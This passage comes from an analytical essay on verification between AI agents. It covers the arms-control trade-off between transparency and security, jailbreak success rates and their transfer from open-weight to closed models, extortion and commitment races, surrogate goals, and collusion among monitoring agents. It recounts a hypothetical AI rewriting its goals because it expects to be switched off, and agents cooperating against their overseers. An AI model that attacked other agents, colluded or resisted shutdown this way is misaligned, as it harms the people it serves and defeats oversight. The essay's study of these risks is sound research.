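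| 80% | 40 | 38.6 | 35 | 34.6 |

In the first case, a deal works if the chance of detection is between about 57 and 70 per cent. Below that range B arms secretly, and above it B expels the monitors. In the second case, the chance of detection must be at least 70 per cent to stop secret arming and at most 50 per cent to keep B from expelling the monitors, so no level of monitoring works. If the monitors learned nothing militarily useful, any chance of detection from 50 per cent up would work. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

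The trade-off is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to pass off as civilian work, because monitors then need more access. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same places. Plants that produce material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so monitoring them reveals little else. Building the bombs takes little space and could happen at many military bases, so verifying a ban on it would require inspecting them all.

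### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections until the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman point out that the office responsible for hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

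Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. They reached no agreement on air and land forces, where verifying limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

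The documents show that officials worried about the trade-off, which is good evidence that it mattered, but it is harder to know how much. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

Other writers think the main obstacle is that some states don't want a deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states are willing to limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state can make a deal even with a hostile rival if monitoring is good enough. But unwillingness and fear of spying are hard to tell apart in practice, because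 a state that plans to cheat and a state that fears spies both turn inspectors away.

The trade-off also depends on what each side thinks it needs to hide. Egel and Vaynman's *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) notes that Soviet leaders changed their minds about what they needed to hide in the mid-1980s, which helped make intrusive inspections acceptable. According to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), some exposure is unavoidable. If a treaty requires a state to list its bases so that others can check them, the list is also a list of targets, and no technology can separate the two. But if inspectors merely happen to see other things at a base, a better-designed tool could leave those out.

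The second problem is extreme when an agent shares its model's weights. An opponent needs to know only what the agent will do in their dealings, but the weights determine everything it would do, including how it would respond to an attack. Nobody can yet extract from the weights only what the opponent needs to know.

### What the weights add for an attacker

Most experiments on attacking language models test jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. An opponent might use similar inputs to make an agent reveal its principal's limits or accept a bad deal, though the success rates below don't measure that.

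According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), an attacker with white-box access to a model can calculate how it responds to small changes in its input, alter its weights, and alter its internal activity while it runs. Only the first threatens an agent that someone else runs, since the other two change only the attacker's copy.

Attackers often need access only to a model's outputs. *ASCII Attack* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded 60.1 per cent of the time across eleven models with a single request to each. Two well-known attacks that require access to an open model have published success rates of 26 and 14 per cent, but these were measured on a different and generally better-defended set of models, so they don't show that the simpler attack is stronger.

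*SoK* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by running the same 16 output-only attacks on closed and open-weight models. The attacks succeeded 26.5 per cent of the time against closed models and 36.8 per cent against open-weight ones. Most of this gap arose because the open-weight models more often answered the harmful request without any attack. When only harmful answers caused by the attacks are counted, the rates are 20.4 and 21.2 per cent.

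*TeleAI-Safety* (2025), which tested 19 attack methods, also found that attacks usually succeeded more often against open-weight models than against closed ones. It attributes the difference to the filters around closed models, which blocked some of the attacks. A filter can keep protecting a deployed agent after its owner discloses the weights, as long as the filter stays secret.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of disclosure, because that would require attacking the same model with and without its weights. The four white-box attacks in *SoK* form a separate group because nobody can run them on closed models. Weights also let an attacker practise privately without limit. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker that the owner blocks after ten attempts succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, but one with its own copy can make 300 attempts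 unseen, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of finding an attack that works, and it then needs to use that attack only once.

### Do attacks carry over to closed models?

Keeping weights secret protects an agent less if attacks found on open-weight models also work on closed ones, but reported success rates vary widely. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), an attack developed on a small open model, Vicuna-7B, succeeded 82 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates against GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 69 per cent on one set of requests and 20 per cent on another. All of these target models were old by late 2026.

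Attacks that use altered images transfer better to newer models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), altered images developed without access to the closed models succeeded 69.2 per cent of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent against Claude 4.7. An agent that reads web pages or scanned documents is therefore exposed to these attacks even if its owner has disclosed nothing about it.

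*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is more sceptical and concludes that jailbreaks don't transfer reliably to closed models. It attributes this to models treating different parts of a request as important, so text that distracts one model from a harmful request may not distract another.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the model where it was found. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest model resisted attacks developed on weaker ones. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), attacks that worked on the more resistant open models transferred best to five closed models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 36 image-recognition models, where attacks transferred better from models whose training had included attacks.

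The owner of a well-defended agent may expose other people's agents to attack by disclosing that agent's weights. Two companies that agree to show each other their models could each gain better attacks on a third company's model without that company's consent.

### Weaknesses the owner can repair

Disclosure can also help the owner if the other side reports what it finds, because a particular attack is often easy to stop once the owner knows about it. *Snare* (2026) tested one family of attacks on models before and after light additional training and found that attacks developed against one version almost never worked on the other. An owner could therefore probably stop a known attack of this kind with light additional training, though an opponent could search for a new one.

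In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. A follow-up study the next year tested three defenses. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found variations on the same weakness.

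Some disclosed facts aren't flaws, so there is nothing to repair. A buyer whose agent reveals that it would pay up to 80 can't fix this by retraining the agent. Other weaknesses can be repaired, but not in time. Britain could have rebuilt its stocks of war material, but it feared that France would meanwhile stop believing its promise of help against Germany.

Disclosing a weakness leads to repair only if the owner learns what the other side found, repair is possible, and it comes before an attack. Verification can delay repair. If agent B has proved a test score for weights with a particular commitment, retraining changes the weights, and the proof no longer covers the agent. B must then repeat the test and the proof or keep running a model with a known weakness. An agreement that relies on proofs about weights should let either side replace its model and specify how soon it must provide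 a proof for the new one.

### When both sides are exposed

Mutual exposure can create a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each side can punish an attack. Suppose A and B each know a weak point of the other, and a strike gains the attacker 10 and makes the victim lose 15. If both must choose at the same moment, each gains 10 by striking, whatever the other does. Both therefore strike, and each ends up losing 5.

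Exposure can deter an attack if the victim can strike back. If it can do so with probability *r*, a first strike is worth 10 − 15*r* on average, which is negative when *r* exceeds two-thirds. Even then, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. At *r* = 0.8, A loses 2 on average by striking unprovoked, so it holds back if it expects B to do the same. But if A expects B to strike first, it loses 15 − 0.8 × 10 = 7 on average by waiting, so it does better to strike first and lose 2.

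Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that both arm and monitor each other. They find that monitoring still exposes each state's weaknesses to attack, because either state can shut out the other's monitors just before attacking. A deal is possible if the trade-off between transparency and security is mild enough for both states, and impossible if it is too severe for either.

Neither side can take back model weights it has disclosed. This may help deterrence, because B still knows A's weaknesses after A stops cooperating. But A can retrain its own model before it attacks. If the near-zero transfer that *Snare* measured holds more widely, B's stored attacks would then probably fail, while A's would still work on B's unchanged model. B would not know that the exposure had become one-sided. To prevent this, each side needs continuing evidence, such as attestation, of which model the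 other is running.

One-sided exposure invites attack, since A gains 10 and risks nothing. If B foresees this, it will refuse to disclose anything unless A is bound not to exploit what it learns. A similar imbalance affected bargaining in Coe and Vaynman's account of the Cold War. American officials thought their open society already gave the Soviet Union more information than they got in return, so they favored inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. Agents built on open-weight models are in a similar position to the United States. Their weights are already public, so mutual disclosure reveals little more about them and lets them examine their closed rivals, which risk more by disclosing.

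In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns against applying Cold War reasoning about mutual vulnerability to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader might expect to escape that vulnerability and would have little reason to accept it in the meantime.

### Proving one property at a time

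The obvious solution is to prove only the fact the other side needs, as with the missile sensor. This requires what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state must be able to limit what a tool collects and confirm that it collects nothing more. That can be awkward for the inspecting side, which may have to reveal how its tool works. Zero-knowledge proofs come closer to meeting the requirement because both sides can examine the protocol. Researchers have studied them as a way to confirm that two warheads match without revealing their design.

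Daley points out that narrow facts can reveal more when combined. A series of reports on how a laboratory uses its chips could reveal how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and hiring, they could reveal its development schedule. A state also has to consider what better AI might later infer from records that a rival stores now. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears such inferences provides less data, its rival becomes less sure of the state's compliance and asks for more access, which makes the state more fearful. He proposes testing what each method leaks over repeated use, including in combination with other data, before the parties rely on it. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but notes that this doesn't show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

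Even a proof that reveals nothing beyond its claim can identify a target. Suppose an attack would succeed against three agents with probabilities of 1, 10 and 40 per cent respectively. An attacker who can't tell them apart and has one attempt succeeds 17 per cent of the time. If each agent can prove how resistant it is, the two stronger ones will do so to deter the attacker. The weakest then stands out even if it stays silent, through the same unraveling that informs an honest buyer, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 40 per cent.

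A proof that an agent will pay on delivery doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't reveal how to defeat the agent. But it doesn't make the agent harder to attack either, because an agent that deals with strangers has to read their messages, and the output-only attacks need no more access than that.

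## Threats and collusion that verification makes credible

An agent that can prove it will pay on delivery can use the same tools to prove it will do harm unless someone pays, because the tools verify what a program will do, whether that means keeping a promise or carrying out a threat.

Without such evidence, one-off threats are usually empty. Suppose agent A demands 10 from agent B and threatens to delete B's files, which would lose A 8. If B refuses, A loses 8 by deleting the files and nothing by giving up, so B can ignore the threat. Clifton's 2020 agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation lists ways a threat can become credible. The threatener may have a record of carrying out threats. It may be inclined to punish others at its own expense, as people do when they reject an unfair split of money and leave both sides with nothing. Or it may have removed its option to back down, which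 verifiable code makes easy. A shows B a program that deletes the files unless 10 arrives, and proves that nothing will stop it. B will then pay if the files are worth more than 10 to it.

Extortion means obtaining something by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. Credible promises can help an extortionist as well as credible threats. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data. A victim who values the data at 40 and sees a 20 per cent chance of getting it back will pay at most 8. If the hacker can prove that payment releases the data, the victim will pay up to 40.

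### Chicken and the race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each driver can go straight or swerve, and does better by doing the opposite of what the other does. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight half the time. They then crash one time in four, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75.

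Suppose A throws out its steering wheel where B can see. B gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and A gets 1.5. But if both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, both get 0. Each driver wants to commit first so that the other has to adapt, and this contest is called a commitment race.

Clifton's agenda notes that transparency in such races can expose a dangerous commitment before it is complete. A country that watches another closely, for example, will probably notice work on a doomsday device while there is still time to object. But transparency also gives a country a reason to build the device, just as a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

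Slow verification can also lead to conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover that their demands clash.

In Chicken, suppose each driver can commit by throwing out its wheel at a random moment during the day before they meet, and the other finds out after a delay. A driver who finds out in time keeps its wheel and swerves. If both plan to commit and the delay is six hours, they crash 44 per cent of the time and get 0.56 each on average. If the delay is one hour, they crash 8 per cent of the time and get 0.92. Planning to commit is better at either delay, because a driver who never commits gets only 0.5 against one who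 does. It is also better against a driver who never commits, because it gets 1.5 instead of 1. Both therefore race to commit, although each would get 1 if neither did. Faster verification makes this race safer, but to stop it, monitoring would have to reveal the preparations, as in the case of the doomsday device.

In a game of Chicken, a driver could promise to go straight only if the other hasn't already committed to doing so. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent might reject this conditional commitment because a rival who knows it will lapse in a clash can safely make high demands.

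The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. In Chicken, both drivers would prefer any split that gives each more than 0.75, including both swerving, to taking their chances. But drivers with different ideas of a fair split would still crash, so the agenda also suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single offer. Before binding itself, each driver would need to verify the other's rule and check that no earlier commitment overrides that rule.

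Commitments that nobody can reverse are also dangerous when they rest on a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to launch its nuclear weapons if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues note that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that people can't intervene, which gives states a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Leaving people able to intervene doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

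### Small gains in credibility

Small gains in credibility could encourage threats, even if perfect verification would remove most causes of conflict. Clifton's only source for this warning is unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, but a simple example shows how small gains could have this effect.

Suppose A can demand 10 from each of many targets. A target would lose between 0 and 40 if A carried out its threat, with every amount equally likely, and only the target knows how much. Carrying out the threat costs A 8. A's commitment is imperfect, so when a target refuses, A carries out the threat only some of the time, and the targets know how often. A target pays if its loss multiplied by that probability exceeds 10.

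| Chance that A carries out the threat | Targets that would pay | A's average gain from a threat | Average loss to both sides from harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | −0.33 | 0 (A makes no threats) |
| 35% | 29% | 0.86 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 58% | 3.83 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 75% | 5.50 | 3.25 |

When credibility rises from 30 to 35 per cent, losses go from zero to their highest level in the table, because threats become profitable while most targets still refuse. Losses fall as credibility rises further. If A could also see how much each target had to lose, it would threaten only those that would pay and would never have to carry out a threat. Extortion would then continue without conflict. The targets' average loss, counting payments as well as harm, rises from 6.4 at 35 per cent credibility to 8.75 at full credibility. Whether more credibility is an improvement therefore depends on whether one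 counts only the waste or also who pays.

### Agents whose goals are visible

An extortionist needs to know what its target cares about. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes AIs that change their own goals, and let others see the change, to be treated better. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) In the paper's story, an AI that cares only about making paperclips expects its programmers to switch it off, so it gives their wishes the same weight as paperclips. It later adds human flourishing to its goals and rewrites its code so that people can read those goals more easily.

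If an AI that valued only paperclips comes to care about people and reveals its new goals, it becomes more trustworthy but also easier to blackmail. A group that could credibly threaten many people could now coerce it, whereas before only a threat to paperclips would have worked. Hiding its goals again may not help much, since an agent's actions tend to reveal them.

Some threats against an agent's visible goal can work even when they are barely credible. Suppose an agent weighs every threat by its probability, and a stranger claims to be able to destroy a quadrillion (10¹⁵) paperclips. If the agent thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true, the expected loss is 1,000 paperclips, so it would give up anything worth less than that. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. An agent that responded only to threats backed by evidence would avoid this problem, but would still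 be vulnerable to anyone who could supply the evidence.

Miller and colleagues mostly stress the advantages of visible goals. An agent that visibly hates to get less than $80 out of $100 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, though two such agents facing each other would get nothing. Their argument is conceptual, with a story and small examples but no experiments. It depends on others being able to confirm that an agent has really changed its goals and will keep the new ones. An AI might hide a program that later restores its old goals, so partners would have to check for such a program as well as read the current goals.

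### Refusing to reward threats

One defense is to become an agent that never gives in. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could publicly change its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail, and blackmailers would then probably leave it alone. In the example above, if the target never pays, a fully credible A loses 8 each time and gains nothing.

Refusing to give in to threats works best as a defense when threateners can see which targets will refuse. If A can't tell, it keeps sending threats until about 41 per cent of its targets are refusers, and until then refusers suffer the harm each time A threatens them. Past that share, A stops sending threats, which protects everyone. If targets can prove they will refuse, A threatens only those who can't prove it.

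B's policy of refusal is itself a commitment to go straight, so it can deter A only if A learns about it before committing to the threat. If A's program is already running and can't stop, B's refusal leads to the crash.

Threats are also hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how to tell blackmail from a barista who won't hand over a latte without payment, or from a bargainer who insists on 80 dollars. One possible test is whether the other side would carry out the harm even if it knew it would not be paid. The barista would still withhold the latte, but A would not bother to delete B's files. To apply this test, B has to verify what A would have done in a situation that never arises, and few of the methods described so far can show that unless B has A's full code.

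Outsiders can also restrict which commitments agents may make. Hammond and colleagues suggest rules on where agents may use commitment devices, and reputation systems that attach a lasting identity to each agent. Reputation can help extortionists too, but an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats has to carry them out at a loss to itself and then escape punishment. An agent that can prove it will carry out a threat doesn't have to do either first, which is a reason to expect reputation to favor promises over threats more than verifiable code does.

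### Surrogate goals

An agent that can't prevent threats might still make them harmless by adopting a surrogate goal, a stand-in that it treats as if it mattered so that threateners target that goal instead of the things its principal values. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against its overseer's real values.

In the extortion example with full credibility, suppose B adopts a surrogate goal that costs A 7 to attack, while a real attack costs 8. B's agent pays in exactly the same cases as before, so the surrogate goal does not reduce extortion. It does protect B's principal, who loses nothing when B refuses and A attacks the surrogate. A still collects 10 from three targets in four and saves 1 each time a target refuses, so its average gain rises from 5.5 to 5.75. The average combined loss to both sides falls from 3.25 to 1.75.

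B doesn't have to fool A, because A cares only about getting paid. Miller and colleagues describe a related idea in which a paperclip-making AI gives itself a visible horror of green paperclips, so that enemies who want to hurt it will make more paperclips. This works against enemies who want to hurt the AI as it now is, but not against an enemy who wants to thwart its original goal.

A does need to verify that B's agent will give in to the new threat as readily as to the old one. If A suspects that only 70 per cent of targets would pay to protect the surrogate, it expects 4.9 from threatening the surrogate and goes back to threatening the real goal, which is worth 5.5. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the target can make up for such doubts by choosing a surrogate that costs the threatener less to attack. In this example, a cost below 5 would be enough.

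The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could show the surrogate goal without revealing how the target will respond to a threat. For A's purposes, the proof should also show that the agent applies the same rule to both kinds of threat, which it could do without revealing the rule. This is feasible for a short program in which one line compares the threat with a limit. It is much harder for a trained network, because advanced AI systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals. According to the agenda, such systems will probably have to signal their goals through their actions, which is slow and could harm their real aims.

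The agenda also points out that once an agent truly cares about its surrogate goal, it has a reason to adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Each has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away far more than it would have with only one surrogate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party is at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they were going to use. The agents keep their demands but make any conflict less destructive.

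The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50 per cent share, and B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. With a "renegotiation" clause, each program makes the same demand, but if the other has the clause too and the demands clash, both try to take over without doomsday devices. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair share, which is an advantage over the careful commitment.

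Agents who expect conflict to be less damaging may make higher demands. Suppose the drivers in Chicken agree to pad their cars so that a crash gives each 0.4 instead of 0. If each still goes straight half the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.85. But in the new equilibrium each goes straight five times in six, they crash 69 per cent of the time, and each gets only 0.58, so the padding makes both worse off unless something stops them from going straight more often.

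The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that might do this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. Suppose a driver expects other cars to be padded, so it decides to go straight five times in six, and it does so whether or not the car it meets is padded. That driver meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

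Either condition requires evidence about what an agent would have done in other circumstances. The center's agenda summarises a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which shows that agents can each prefer to join a scheme that leaves none of them worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. The proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, that they can precisely verify how each other's commitments would have responded to other commitments, and that they don't expect agents that stay out to bargain harder against agents that join. Surrogate goals might need less evidence, because an agent could hand all its bargaining to a successor and others would only have to check the successor's goals, but the center lists this as an open question.

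The center's current agenda aims mainly to keep safe Pareto improvements possible. The center expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but fears that hasty commitments by early AIs or their developers could rule them out. It plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, to study when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements, and to prepare AI systems to help with the research. Its informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject. It also worries that training models to avoid bad commitments could delay good ones.

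In one of the center's examples, developers take the ordinary precaution of forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. It thinks the risk would be minimal, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm that an AI had used the exception only then.

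### Collusion

All these replies aim to make agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues call cooperation between AI systems "AI collusion" when people don't want it. It usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, and price fixing is the standard example.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 6 to make, to 100 customers who will each pay up to 10. If both charge 10, they share the customers and each earns 200. If one charges 9, it sells to everyone and earns 300, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 9, each earns 150. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the temptation to undercut keeps the price down for customers. If the sellers' agents can verify each other's pricing programs, two copies of DUPOC that treat a price of 10 as cooperation will both charge 10. Compared with both charging 9, each seller earns 50 more and the customers pay 100 more in total.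 Human cartels have to worry about secret discounts and can't ask a court to enforce their agreements, but these agents would have neither problem.

Pricing algorithms can raise prices without verification. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that adopted such algorithms from 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent. The programs adjusted to data such as past prices, competitors and the weather, and could learn, without anyone intending it, that high prices were profitable. With mutual verification, agents wouldn't need to learn this through repeated play, so agents that meet only once could also collude.

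Collusion also matters for several AI safety proposals in which agents criticise or monitor other agents, because these proposals depend on the agents not cooperating against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues model this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent is tempted to report the other, and collusion is the outcome in which neither does.

The same theory suggests how to prevent collusion. Duclaux and colleagues consider a designer who controls what agents can learn about each other. Their theorem about undetectable deviations shows that mutual silence is no longer a pure-strategy equilibrium if either agent could become one that reports without the other being able to notice the change beforehand. Because cooperation appeared abruptly in their experiments, a designer can't assume that a little more transparency will bring only a little more collusion. The researchers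 expect a similar effect in advanced language models but haven't tested it.

Withholding code and proofs from agents that are meant to check each other removes one support for collusion, but others may remain. Agents built on the same model have much in common before they exchange any evidence, and the language models that were told they were similar cooperated without reading any code. Duclaux and colleagues also cite, as motivation, reports on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents worked towards a shared goal even when this seemed to go against their individual interests.
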